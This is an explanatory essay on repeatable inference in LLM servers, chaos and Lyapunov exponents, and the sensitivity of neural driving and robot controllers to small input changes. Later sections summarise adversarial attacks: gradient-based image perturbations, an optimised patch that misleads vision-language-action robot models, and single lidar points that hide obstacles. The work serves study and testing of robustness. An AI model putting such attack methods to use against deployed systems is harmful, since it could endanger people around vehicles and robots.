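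Even with batch-invariant kernels, outputs can vary if the server switches between kernels according to the load. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5 per cent) in its ordinary mode. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang avoid switching by always using one conservative kernel for each operation. In Xin and colleagues' tests, this made each output token take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as with standard settings. Their own system keeps the faster kernels and fixes in advance the few values that would otherwise trigger a switch. With it, each token takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings.

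Other developers have tried to reduce the slowdown in different ways. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling eleven requests, only one of which has to be repeatable. Batch-invariant kernels slow down all eleven, and total output falls by 56 per cent. *CoRun* (2026) describes a server that pads its batches to control their shapes, so that ordinary fast kernels always add in the same order. It processes 15 to 324 per cent more than batch-invariant serving. All these figures come from developers comparing their own systems with rivals, so they may be flattering. But they suggest that the early slowdown of 1.6 to 2 times was mostly an engineering problem rather than an unavoidable result of making outputs repeatable.

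### An argument against deterministic inference

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against forcing a language model to give one answer, because the model represents a probability distribution over answers and reducing it to one hides both what the model can do and how it can fail. A model may look safe in a single greedy run but occasionally give a dangerous answer under sampling.

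The first experiment covers 17 models and four language-understanding tasks, each in its original wording and three reworded versions. It compares one greedy answer with the majority vote of ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. The measure is the average accuracy on the reworded versions divided by the accuracy on the original. For Claude, Anthropic's model, this ratio was between 0.85 and 0.91 with voting and between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding.

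This comparison changes both the decoding rule and the number of answers, and it doesn't test batch invariance. Running the ten-sample vote on a batch-invariant server with the same ten seeds would give the same ten answers each time. vLLM's examples combine sampling with batch invariance, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists non-greedy sampling as compatible with its deterministic mode. The reported gap is also a little puzzling. If a model answers with a single letter, greedy decoding already picks the most probable letter, so a vote of ten samples should on average do no better. The advantage of voting presumably depends on models writing something before they answer.

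Accidental variation from rounding is also a poor guide to the range of outputs a model can produce. If one token has a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, sampling will pick the second in about two runs out of five. Greedy decoding on a busy server will almost never pick it, because rounding errors are too small to change which token ranks first. Joshi and colleagues want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty and not "uncontrolled numeric noise", which is a reason to use batch-invariant kernels.

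Joshi and colleagues are right, however, to warn against relying on one greedy answer. If a harmful answer has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each sample, a greedy run will probably never produce it, while 100 samples have a 63 per cent chance of including it at least once. With stored seeds and repeatable arithmetic, the tester can then reproduce that answer and study it. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging, but object to making them the norm for deployment and evaluation.

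### A dedicated onboard computer

A computer in a car or an aircraft can avoid the batch problem by running one network on one camera image at a time. The batch size is then always one, so other users' requests can't affect the sums. According to He's analysis, the same image should give the same output to the last bit. Developers can check this by replaying a recorded drive twice.

To give the same output for the same input every time, a network must not use operations with atomic adds. The software must also not choose its kernels by timing several candidates at start-up, since a different one might be fastest on another day. Qin and colleagues' server rejects any configuration not fixed in advance for this reason. The hardware and libraries must stay the same too. A fleet with two generations of computers may produce two different outputs from the same recording, even if each output is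 perfectly repeatable on its own machine.

By contrast, the actions of a robot that sends its camera images to a shared server can depend on the server's load. An intermediate case is a car whose software cuts out every object in an image and classifies all the cut-outs as one batch. The score for a pedestrian may then depend very slightly on how many parked cars are in view. The system is still deterministic, since the same image always produces the same batch, but testing the pedestrian's cut-out alone may not reproduce the score exactly.

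### Thread timing and sensor arrival

A robot's software usually consists of several programs running at the same time, such as one that reads the camera, one that tracks objects and one that plans. The operating system shares the processor between them. Chance and colleagues explain that the order of events can change if the scheduler picks arbitrarily among threads (strands of execution) of equal priority, or if there are more processes than processor cores. The debugging tool rr runs everything on a single core to control the order.

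Such timing differences can have a much bigger effect than rounding because they change which data the network receives. In the earlier example of a car approaching at 5.4 metres per second, the controller brakes at a distance of 9.46 metres but not at 10. If the reading of 9.46 metres arrives a millisecond too late, the controller uses the previous reading of 10 metres, and the car does not brake until the next step, 54 centimetres further on. The network is deterministic in both cases, but an engineer who knows only that the car was at the same place and speed will see two different actions.

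### Driving simulators that don't repeat

Engineers test driving software in simulators partly because they expect to repeat a scene exactly. Chance and colleagues tested this expectation on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator based on the Unreal game engine. They ran scenes repeatedly with the same vehicle and pedestrian actions and compared the resulting paths. Positions deviated from their mean by up to 59 centimetres, while the team considered 1 centimetre acceptable for testing in a city. CARLA stayed within that limit only if the computer's load was at most 75 per cent and the simulation stopped at the first collision.

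One possible cause is a varying time step. Game engines often set the length of the next physics step to the time the last image took to draw, which keeps a game smooth on slow computers. In a simple simulator that moves a car at the speed it had at the start of each step, a car that brakes from 6 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared travels 3.75 metres in the first second with steps of 0.1 seconds, and about 3.63 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds. The exact distance is 3.5 metres. A background task that slows down the drawing can therefore change the car's position by about 12 centimetres. A fixed time step removes this cause, but thread scheduling can still vary.

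Simulation tests of driving software can be flaky, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail with nothing changed. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a recent study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which one-third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, for reasons including bugs and the rendering engine. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a much lower rate of 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the definition of a failed test. The rate therefore seems to depend heavily on the simulator, the scenes and the criteria for passing. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names physics computation, image rendering and concurrency as sources of the variation.

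Hidden inputs make the problem harder to diagnose. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it managed to place in the scene. Two runs with the same settings may therefore contain different traffic. Repeating runs to average out the variation is slow, since the scenarios in that study took about 13 minutes each.

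The 2022 team discarded its flaky tests. That makes it easier to build a clean dataset, but it may throw away the most informative scenes. If a shift of a few centimetres determines whether a car passes a test, the car was probably close to failing in every run. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead looks for failures that occur in more than one simulator. This gives more confidence in the failures it finds, but it could miss a real failure that only one simulator models well.

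An unrepeatable simulator also makes a deterministic controller look stochastic. A tester who sees different results in repeated runs should first replay the recorded sensor data and stored state into the controller alone. If its outputs match, the variation comes from the simulator.

### What the input has to include

Xin and colleagues write a language model's output as a function of everything that can affect it:

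y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

The output is batch-invariant if it is the same for every B, with everything else fixed. The formula describes servers, but each symbol has a counterpart in a car.

| Symbol | On a language-model server | In a car |
|---|---|---|
| x | The prompt | The sensor readings that reached the network, and any stored state |
| s | The seed for sampling | The state of any random-number generator |
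| M | The model's code and weights | The same |
| D | The serving program, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs | The onboard computer, its libraries and the number format |
| T | The fixed choices of kernels | The same |
| B | The other requests in the batch and any stored results from earlier text | Other work on the same processor, and the order in which messages arrive |

A user who sends the same prompt twice fixes only x, and perhaps s. The provider controls M, D and T and may change them without notice, and B changes from moment to moment, so the provider can call the server deterministic while the user calls it non-deterministic.

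A controller can be made repeatable by fixing the conditions that affect its output besides the nominal input, such as the batch size, the kernels and the schedule for reading the sensors, or by recording those conditions and treating them as part of the input. Recording is often enough for investigating an accident, provided the log shows which reading the network used at each step, not just when the sensor took it. If a replay with the same weights, hardware and software still gives a different output, the log is missing an input.

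## Sensitivity and chaos defined

A controller on the road rarely receives exactly the same input twice, so engineers also need to know how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the difference stays small as the machine keeps running.

### Slope, Jacobian and Lipschitz constant

For a function of one variable, sensitivity is the slope. If the slope is 3, a small change in the input changes the output by three times as much. The braking controller has two inputs, so its score has two slopes at each point. At d = 10 and v = 6, the score falls by 1 for each extra metre of distance and rises by 2 for each extra metre per second of speed. The list of these slopes, here (−1, 2), is the Jacobian. For a network with several outputs, the Jacobian is a table with one row for each output and one column for each input. Multiplying the Jacobians of the layers gives the Jacobian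 of the whole network.

The Jacobian usually varies with the input. When the obstacle is between two and three seconds away, both of the braking controller's middle neurons are off, so the score stays at −1 and both slopes are zero. When the obstacle is more than three seconds away, the slopes are −0.5 and 1.5.

The Lipschitz constant describes the worst case. It is the smallest number L for which

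|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L·|x′ − x|

holds for every pair of inputs. For the braking score, L is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. This gives a guarantee of the kind in EASA's stability formula: if two inputs are less than δ apart, their scores are less than 2.24·δ apart. The number depends on the units, though. With speed in kilometres per hour, the same controller has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.14.

The exact constant is hard to compute for a large network, but multiplying the largest possible stretch of each layer gives an easy upper bound. For the braking controller, this bound is 3.86 × 1.12 = 4.3, nearly twice the true value, partly because it allows for both middle neurons being on together, which never happens. With more layers, the overestimates multiply. An engineer who calculates a very large bound therefore can't tell whether the network is sensitive or the bound is loose.

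### Jumps at a threshold

The braking controller's score changes gradually, but its decision switches abruptly at a threshold. At d = 10, the car brakes at any speed above 5.5 metres per second. Speeds of 5.499 and 5.501 give scores of −0.002 and 0.002, so the car brakes at the second speed but not at the first. The decision has no Lipschitz constant, because two inputs on either side of the threshold can be arbitrarily close and still lead to different actions.

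A jump of this kind matters only near the threshold. If the speed sensor is accurate to within 0.1, the decision at 10 metres is in doubt only for measured speeds between 5.4 and 5.6, and an engineer can calculate this range in advance. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a network's decision, also depend on a nearby threshold. In a chaotic system, however, tiny errors eventually spoil the forecast from almost every starting point.

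### Repetition, boundedness and the Lyapunov exponent

Chaos arises when a system applies a rule repeatedly, using each output as the next input. Applying a steep function such as y = 1000x once is not enough, because it magnifies every error only once and by a known factor of 1000.

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast two nearly identical trajectories separate. If they start a tiny distance e₀ apart and are a distance eₙ apart after n steps, then roughly

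eₙ = e₀·e^(λn)

where the e without a subscript is the number 2.718. The exact definition takes the average rate over an endless run, for an initial difference that shrinks towards zero. For a rule f with one variable, this becomes the average logarithm of the slope's size along the trajectory:

λ = limit, as n grows, of (1/n)·[ln|f′(x₀)| + ln|f′(x₁)| + … + ln|f′(xₙ₋₁)|]

A system with several variables has several Lyapunov exponents. The UC Santa Cruz course notes *Lyapunov exponents* describe a tiny sphere of starting points that the system deforms into an ellipsoid. Each axis of the ellipsoid grows or shrinks at its own rate, and the exponents are these rates. The largest exponent matters most for prediction because the fastest-growing error soon dominates the others.

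A positive exponent alone doesn't make a system chaotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008, revised 2024) gives the example of the rule x → 1.1x. Starting from 0.5, x reaches about 6,890 after 100 steps. Starting from 0.501, it reaches about 6,904. The gap has grown exponentially, but so has x, so the forecast is still only 0.2 per cent out. In a chaotic system, x stays within fixed limits, so a growing error soon becomes as large as the whole range of possible values. The system must keep stretching small differences and folding the results back into the same space.

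| Largest exponent | Does the state stay bounded? | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Yes | Stable: small differences die out | x → 0.5x |
| Zero | Yes | Neutral: differences persist or grow slowly | Points circling at slightly different speeds |
| Positive | Yes | Chaotic | x → 4x(1 − x), from almost any start between 0 and 1 |
| Positive | No | Unstable but not chaotic | x → 1.1x |

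The second row comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chaos*, which describes points that circle a centre faster the further out they are. Suppose a point at a distance of 1 turns at 1 radian per second and a point at 1.01 turns at 1.01 radians per second. After 100 seconds they are 1 radian apart, so this system is sensitive too. But a measurement ten times as accurate makes the forecast last ten times as long, which is never true of a chaotic system.

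Mathematicians and scientists have not agreed on a precise definition of chaos, and the encyclopedia lists counterexamples to every candidate. Scientists typically use the positive exponent. The rule x → 4x(1 − x) shows one difficulty with this. If x starts at exactly 0.75, it stays there. The exponent is positive because the slope at that point is −2, and x is bounded, but x never changes. This is why the table includes the words "almost any start", and why many definitions also require that trajectories never settle into a repeating pattern.

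### The map x → 4x(1 − x)

This rule maps any number between 0 and 1 to a number between 0 and 1, so x stays bounded. The table shows how x changes from two starting values that differ by a thousandth.

| Step | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9956 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0692 | 0.0187 |
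| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.7650 | 0.1066 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.6202 | 0.5768 |

By step 10, the first run can't be used to predict the second. The difference between them grows unevenly, and it shrinks between steps 2 and 3. The slope of the rule is 4 − 8x. When x is between 0.375 and 0.625, the slope's absolute value is less than 1, so the rule pulls nearby values together. Outside that range, it pushes them apart.

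A change of variable gives the average rate. Write x as sin²θ for some angle θ. Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = (2 sin θ cos θ)² = sin²(2θ)

Each step therefore doubles the angle and any error in it. Over a long run, the error's average growth rate is the same in θ as in x, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, about 0.69 per step.

An error that doubles at every step grows by a factor of about 8.6 billion in 33 steps. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore grows to about 0.9, nearly the whole range of x. Making the measurement ten times as accurate delays this by only 3.3 steps, because the error takes 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold.

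Rounding is enough to start this process. A computer working in double precision makes errors of about 10⁻¹⁶, which grow to order 1 in about 50 steps. The expressions 4x(1 − x) and 4x − 4x² are mathematically equal, but programs that iterate them will give unrelated numbers after about 50 steps.

### The prediction horizon

The prediction horizon is the number of steps before the error exceeds what the user can tolerate. Setting e₀·e^(λn) equal to the tolerance and solving for n gives

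n = (1/λ)·ln(tolerance / initial error)

With λ = ln 2, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ and a tolerance of 0.1, the forecast horizon is about 30 steps. The horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so it grows only slowly as sensors improve, whereas halving λ doubles it.

The formula is a rule of thumb. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Lyapunov Exponent*, the exponent strictly describes infinitely small errors over infinite time, whereas real errors and forecasts are finite. Growth also varies from step to step. The encyclopedia's main entry on chaos gives an example in which an error grows by factors of 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 in five steps. The total growth is a factor of 32, the same as doubling five times, but after two steps the error is 12 times its original size, while the formula would give 4. A forecaster who needs only two steps, or who knows that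 the system is in a region where errors shrink, should use the local rate. The formula also stops applying once the error is as large as the system's whole range, because the error can't grow any further.

A chaotic system may be easy to control even over periods too long to predict. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), discussing brains, points out that someone who can send the right kind of signal can steer a chaotic system, provided the corrections arrive before the divergence grows too large. For example, the rule x → 4x(1 − x) doubles small deviations from 0.75 at each step. A person who measures x to within 0.001 at every step and subtracts the measured deviation can keep x within about 0.002 of 0.75 indefinitely. Without corrections, a measurement of the same precision would support a forecast of about ten steps.

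### Determinism without predictability

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made the classic statement of determinism in the early nineteenth century. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all of it. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" to such an intelligence. This certainty requires perfect measurements and unlimited computing power as well as determinism.

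The mathematician Henri Poincaré had already seen that the first of these could fail. He used the example of a cyclone, where an error of a tenth of a degree in the observations can make the place of landfall look random. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, turned the idea into a general argument and gave a simple system that behaves this way. It describes a layer of fluid heated from below:

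rate of change of X = 10(Y − X)

rate of change of Y = 28X − Y − XZ

rate of change of Z = XY − (8/3)Z

X is the strength of the circulation, and Y and Z describe differences in temperature. The equations contain no random term, but when Lorenz computed 6,000 steps, the circulation kept reversing direction at irregular intervals.

Lorenz argued that a system that stays within bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, its future would then closely follow its past, and it would keep nearly repeating itself. So if a bounded system never settles into near-repetition, small differences in it can't always stay small. Lorenz concluded that for such a system, prediction of the distant future is "impossible by any method, unless the present conditions are known exactly". He was cautious about applying this to the real atmosphere, where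 the limit on prediction could be "a few days or a few centuries".

Lorenz also found a pattern in the successive peaks of Z. Each peak nearly determined the next, and he idealised the relation as a rule that doubles a number M if it is below ½ and replaces it with 2 − 2M if it is above ½. Errors in M double at each step. Substituting x = sin²(πM/2) turns this rule into x → 4x(1 − x), so both rules have the Lyapunov exponent ln 2.

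An undated blog post, *How chaotic is chaos?*, measures how much precision is needed to solve Lorenz's equations accurately. To estimate how long a solution stays accurate, it runs the solver 100 times, adding small random errors at each step in proportion to the solver's own estimated error, and checks when the runs diverge. Ordinary double precision gives the correct trajectory up to about t = 35. Reaching t = 60 required errors of about 10⁻³² per step, and the calculation took 501 seconds instead of 4. The post criticises several machine-learning papers that claim to forecast chaotic systems. In one, the forecast ended at t = 15, before small errors would have grown enough to matter. The methods may forecast well over that period, but the test is too short to show how hard chaotic systems are to forecast.

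Some things remain predictable past the prediction horizon. An inaccurate run of Lorenz's equations still traces the right overall shape and gives roughly correct long-run averages. Weather forecasters start many runs from slightly different conditions and report, for example, that 30 per cent of them produced rain. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on chaos calls it a myth that chaotic systems are unpredictable.

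Philosophers now usually separate determinism from predictability. The same entry treats determinism as a property of the model and predictability as dependent on what somebody knows. It rejects Karl Popper's argument that unpredictability implies indeterminism as a confusion of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* goes further and concludes that for finite beings the two are "simply not logically connected at all". An indeterministic system can also be predictable in aggregate. If the stochastic version of the braking controller brakes with a probability of 0.73, nobody can foresee its next decision, but in 10,000 independent decisions at the same distance and speed it will almost certainly brake between 7,100 and 7,500 times.

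### Two barriers to prediction

Laplace's two extra requirements correspond to two barriers to prediction. Someone may not know the starting state well enough, or may know it perfectly but have no faster way to find the outcome than to work through every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram named the second barrier computational irreducibility in the 1980s.

Predicting the rule x → 4x(1 − x) requires a precise starting value but not step-by-step calculation. If the starting value is written as sin²θ, each step doubles θ, so the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), and one can calculate the thousandth value without the 999 before it. But this requires knowing θ to about 300 decimal places, because each doubling loses one binary digit of precision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Chaos* gives the general result that N bits of information about a chaotic system's future require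 at least N bits about its present.

The Collatz problem has only the second barrier. You start with a whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat. Starting from 27, the sequence climbs to 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 steps. The input is exact, so measurement error plays no part. But nobody knows a general formula for the number of steps, so you find it by computing the sequence.

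Proving that no shortcut exists is usually very hard, so most claims that a particular program is irreducible are conjectures. The braking controller isn't irreducible, since its two middle neurons simplify to "brake when d is less than 2v − 1". Large networks may also contain parts that never affect a decision, but finding them takes work. The second barrier hardly matters for one forward pass, because the number of operations is fixed and a computer that can run the controller in real time can find the answer in a fraction of a second.

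### What an exact copy can predict

An engineer can meet Lorenz's condition that the present state be known exactly when the system is a digital computer, because its state is a finite string of bits that can be copied in full. Weather forecasters can never meet this condition. Two identical computers that run x → 4x(1 − x) from the same stored number will agree at step 1,000 and at step 1,000,000, although both will have left the true mathematical trajectory long before. Chaos in the software therefore does not prevent someone with a copy of the program and its state from predicting what it will do, as long as the arithmetic gives the same results each time.

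Such a copy shows what the controller will do with a given input. But to know whether the car will brake ten seconds from now, the engineer would need the distance and speed at that time. Those depend on the road, the brakes and the driver in front, which the copy doesn't include. A simulator can model them, but its starting state comes from measurements, so the first barrier applies again.

A copy of the controller also handles only one input at a time. A greyscale image with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness can take about 10^2,408,240 forms. No computer could test them all, so finding out whether the controller ever makes a certain mistake requires a way to reason about many inputs together. The lack of a shortcut is a serious problem for this task, even though each run is quick.

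### Whether a single forward pass can be chaotic

By the usual definition, one forward pass can't be chaotic, because a Lyapunov exponent needs a rule that repeats indefinitely. But a deep network transforms a list of numbers repeatedly, so some physicists and machine-learning researchers treat each layer as one step in time. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues did this in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). They found that in very wide networks with random weights, two similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer if the weights are small, and separate exponentially if the weights are large.

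Storm, Linander and colleagues (2024), in *Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to trained networks. They measured how much a network with L hidden layers stretches a tiny change in the input, in the direction that it stretches most, and divided the logarithm by L:

λ = (1/L)·ln(largest stretch)

They first trained networks to tell points inside a circle from those outside it. In narrow networks, the exponent was large and positive in a ridge along the circle, where the answer changes, and lower elsewhere. They then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, which it did with 98.88 per cent accuracy. The exponent was very small or negative for typical examples of each digit and larger near the boundaries between digits. Images with larger exponents were also more likely to be misclassified. The exponent may therefore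 be a useful warning of misclassification, whether or not one calls the network chaotic.

There are two standard objections to calling a layered network chaotic. The first is that it has a finite number of layers, so there is no long run over which to take an average. Taken strictly, this would also exclude the weather, since no physical system runs forever and scientists always calculate Lyapunov exponents over finite times. The second, which Storm and colleagues acknowledge, is that each layer has its own weights and may have a different number of neurons, so the network never applies the same rule twice. This isn't decisive either, because exponents also exist for some systems whose rule keeps changing, including networks with random weights and ever more layers.

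Storm and colleagues' own measurements give a better reason not to call these networks chaotic. As they added layers to the circle network, the total stretch at the boundary levelled off. Training had made it just large enough to turn the small gap between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the boundary into a clear difference in output. If the total stops growing, the exponent per layer falls towards zero as the network gets deeper. In the middle of the circle, deeper networks shrank differences further. A chaotic system would keep magnifying differences almost everywhere, whereas these networks behaved more like a smoothed threshold, magnifying differences near the boundary and suppressing them in the middle.

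"Sensitive" is a more accurate word than "chaotic" for a forward pass. For a single pass, the finite-time exponent contains the same information as the largest stretch in the Jacobian. An exponent of 0.3 per layer over 16 layers means that the network magnifies small changes by up to about 120 times. The function y = 1000x is not chaotic, but splitting it into three layers that each multiply by 10 gives it an exponent of 2.3 per layer.

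Chaos in the ordinary sense becomes possible when the same network runs repeatedly and its output affects its next input. This feedback occurs in recurrent networks, in language models that take their own earlier words as input, and in controllers that move a machine. For a controller, one can measure the Lyapunov exponent of the whole loop of controller and machine.

### The objection that computers must eventually repeat

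A digital program has a finite number of possible states. If it runs without new input, it must eventually return to an earlier state, and because it is deterministic, it will then repeat the same cycle forever. Such a program therefore cannot be chaotic in the strict sense.

Coarse rounding makes the effect easy to see. Applying x → 4x(1 − x) repeatedly from x = 0.30, and rounding to two decimals each time, gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.04, 0.15, 0.51, 1.00 and 0.00, after which x stays at 0.

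Lorenz raised this objection himself and answered that one can ignore it if the number of possible states far exceeds the number of steps anyone will run. Double precision has roughly 10¹⁶ distinguishable values between 0 and 1. A rule that jumped among them as if at random would typically start repeating after about 100 million steps, the square root of that number. Errors grow to full size in only about 50 steps, so the program behaves like a chaotic system for nearly all of that time.

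A program with many possible states can still stop behaving chaotically after a few steps, as happens with Lorenz's doubling rule. Lorenz noted that the rule's sequences end if the starting number is an odd number divided by a power of two, and binary computers store every fraction in that form. Each step moves the binary digits one place to the left, so a starting value such as 0.3 has none left after about 55 steps. An engineer who claims that a program behaves chaotically therefore has to check how long it runs before repeating, not just count its states.

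The objection is weak for a controller in a moving machine. The program keeps receiving new sensor readings, so it can return to an earlier internal state and then do something different.

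## Small input changes that alter a single decision

At a distance of 10 metres and a closing speed of 5.6 metres per second, the braking controller's score is 0.2 and the car brakes. If the speed reading is 0.1 metres per second lower, the score is 0 and the car does not brake. The change in decision comes from a threshold rather than from chaos.

### Margin and slope

The margin is the gap between the chosen action's score and the runner-up's. The braking controller has only one score, so its margin, here 0.2, is the distance from that score to the threshold.

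To find the smallest change that flips the decision, one also needs the slopes, which are −1 for distance and 2 for speed. Lowering the speed by 0.1 is enough on its own, and so is raising the distance by 0.2. The shortest change combines the two in proportion to their slopes. Raising d by 0.04 and lowering v by 0.08 takes 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2 off the score, and the length of this change is √(0.04² + 0.08²), or about 0.09. In general,

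smallest change = margin / length of the list of slopes

which here is 0.2/√5. The formula is exact only if the slopes stay the same all the way to the threshold. For a large network it gives an estimate, and proving that no smaller change flips the decision takes other methods.

A small input error can change a decision even when the margin is large. If a programmer multiplied all the controller's scores by 100, the margin would grow from 0.2 to 20, but the same error of 0.1 in the speed would still stop the car from braking.

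### Worst-case changes and random noise

A controller that reads a camera image has far more inputs than the braking controller, so its decisions are much easier to flip on purpose. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of a million pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness, and exceeds the decision threshold by a margin of 5. Brightening any pixel by one level raises or lowers the score by 0.00001, so turning one pixel from black to white changes it by only about 0.003. But someone who knows the weights can darken by one level every pixel whose brightness raises the score, and brighten the rest by one level. Together these changes lower the score by 10, twice the margin, and nobody looking at the image would notice them.

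Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because most of the increases and decreases cancel. The typical total change in the score is 0.00001 × √1,000,000 = 0.01. To shift the score by 5, random noise would have to change a typical pixel by 500 levels, which is more than the pixel's full range. The worst-case change produces the same shift with an average of only half a level per pixel. A network can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail on a far smaller, designed change.

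A real network's slopes vary with the input, but a computer can calculate all of them for a given image, together called the gradient, by working backwards through the layers. This takes about as much computation as a few forward passes. To create an adversarial example, an attacker moves each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the network's output worse, recalculates the gradient and repeats. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) cites papers by Szegedy and colleagues from 2013 and Goodfellow and colleagues from 2014 for the discovery that extremely small changes can produce obviously wrong outputs.

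Kent used five such steps to attack ResNet18, an 18-layer image network that he had trained to recognise dishes of food. The difference between the original and altered images had grown about 747-fold by the output. Treating each layer as a step in time, he calculated an exponent of 0.368 per layer. The growth factor depends partly on his measure of distance, which averages over the numbers in the image or output. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 numbers and the output only 101, so the factor would be about 19 in ordinary straight-line distance.

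Kent's other results fit a steep function better than a chaotic one. If differences grew exponentially at a rate of 0.368 per layer, a network with 152 layers would magnify them by about 10²⁴. Kent's overall magnification was only 847 for ResNet152, compared with 781 for ResNet18. It also stayed roughly the same when he made the initial change up to a thousand times larger.

### Patches in front of a robot's camera

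An attacker can rarely alter every pixel that a robot's camera records, but may be able to put a printed patch in view. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Earlier attacks assumed the attacker could see the robot's whole run, but Wang and colleagues used only a short opening stretch to design one fixed patch, which they kept in all the later images. They placed the patch where the network's attention was strongest and optimised it to hide the target object and bend the robot's path. The patch significantly reduced success rates in simulation and on real robots.

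A patch also covers part of the scene, so a drop in success doesn't by itself show that the patch's design mattered. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) makes a related objection, that earlier work on longer attacks did not compare the robot's runs with similar runs without an adversarial patch. A robot might fail to recover only because something had blocked its view, or because its actions had been wrong for so long. The right comparison is with a plain patch of the same size, kept in view for the same time.

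### One stray lidar point

Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun tested the lidar obstacle detector in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and reported the results in a March 2019 article and a later letter to Communications of the ACM. They took recordings from Apollo's own training data, in which one frame normally has more than 100,000 points, and added ten random points outside the driving area. In 27 of 1,000 tests, the software then failed to detect an obstacle on the road. One of the ten points was enough to cause the failure in 24 of those 27 tests, and two points were enough in the other three.

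An extra point could be a speck in the air or ordinary sensor noise. The letter answered earlier contributors who had warned that networks fail on data unlike their training data. The failures Zhou and Sun reported occurred on training data with only one or two points added.

Zhou and Sun found that a single random point could cause the failure in 24 out of 27 cases, but they looked only at tests that had already failed, so this is not the chance that any given point causes a failure. The 1,000 tests used 10,000 random points, and at least 24 of them could cause a failure alone, which suggests a rate of very roughly one in 400. The obstacle also went missing in one frame, and a car receives several frames a second. But a one-in-400 chance is high for a change that should make no difference.

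The software engineer David Parnas replied that the danger exists whenever developers do not know precisely what their program will do, whether or not it uses a neural network. This is fair, although an engineer can read the rules of a conventional program to find out why a point outside the road matters.

### Haze, darkness and noise on the road

Weather and lighting change most of the pixels at once, but not in the direction that an attacker would choose. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested their effect on Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters that plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation for it. They altered the images from 1,996 recorded driving scenes in eight ways, five of which are in the table.

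| Change to the images | Rise in average error | Explanation changed | Path shifted by more than 5 m in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 0.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light haze | 0.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Brightness cut to 40% | 0.05 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Dense fog | 0.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Strong noise | 0.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Light haze noticeably moved the planned path in 18.1 per cent of scenes, yet it seems to have almost no effect on the average error. This error is the distance between the planned path and the one the recorded car took, and it was 2.00 metres on the original images. The changes largely cancel out in the average because the new path is sometimes closer to the recorded one and sometimes further away.

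The 5 metres are the square root of the sum of the squared shifts at 64 points along the path, not the shift at any single point. A path that moved by 63 centimetres at every point would just reach the limit. A shift of that size could still matter on a narrow street.

Part of the shift may come from random sampling of the model's words. Priyadershi and Frtunikj used the same seed for the clear and altered images, but a slight shift in the probabilities can still change a word and everything after it. Running the clear images again with a second seed would show how far the plan moves when the images stay the same. The explanations were still a useful warning sign, because the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, by the same total measure, when the explanation changed, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same.

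All of this fog was simulated. *FogDrive* (2026), which introduces a set of artificial driving scenes, explains that researchers accept this because real fog comes with different light and traffic. Usually nobody has recorded the same scene in clear weather, so researchers can't tell which difference changed the output.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the live camera images of a real Volkswagen Passat on a 450-metre public street. A network with eight main layers, trained on 150 drives and 292,000 images, steered the car. Some alterations that caused only small average steering errors on recorded images made the real car leave its lane or collide, while others that looked severe on the recordings had little visible effect on the drive. The average error over separate images is therefore a poor way to identify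 dangerous alterations. One reason, in the camera tests, was that the steering errors varied a lot, so a low average could include some large mistakes.

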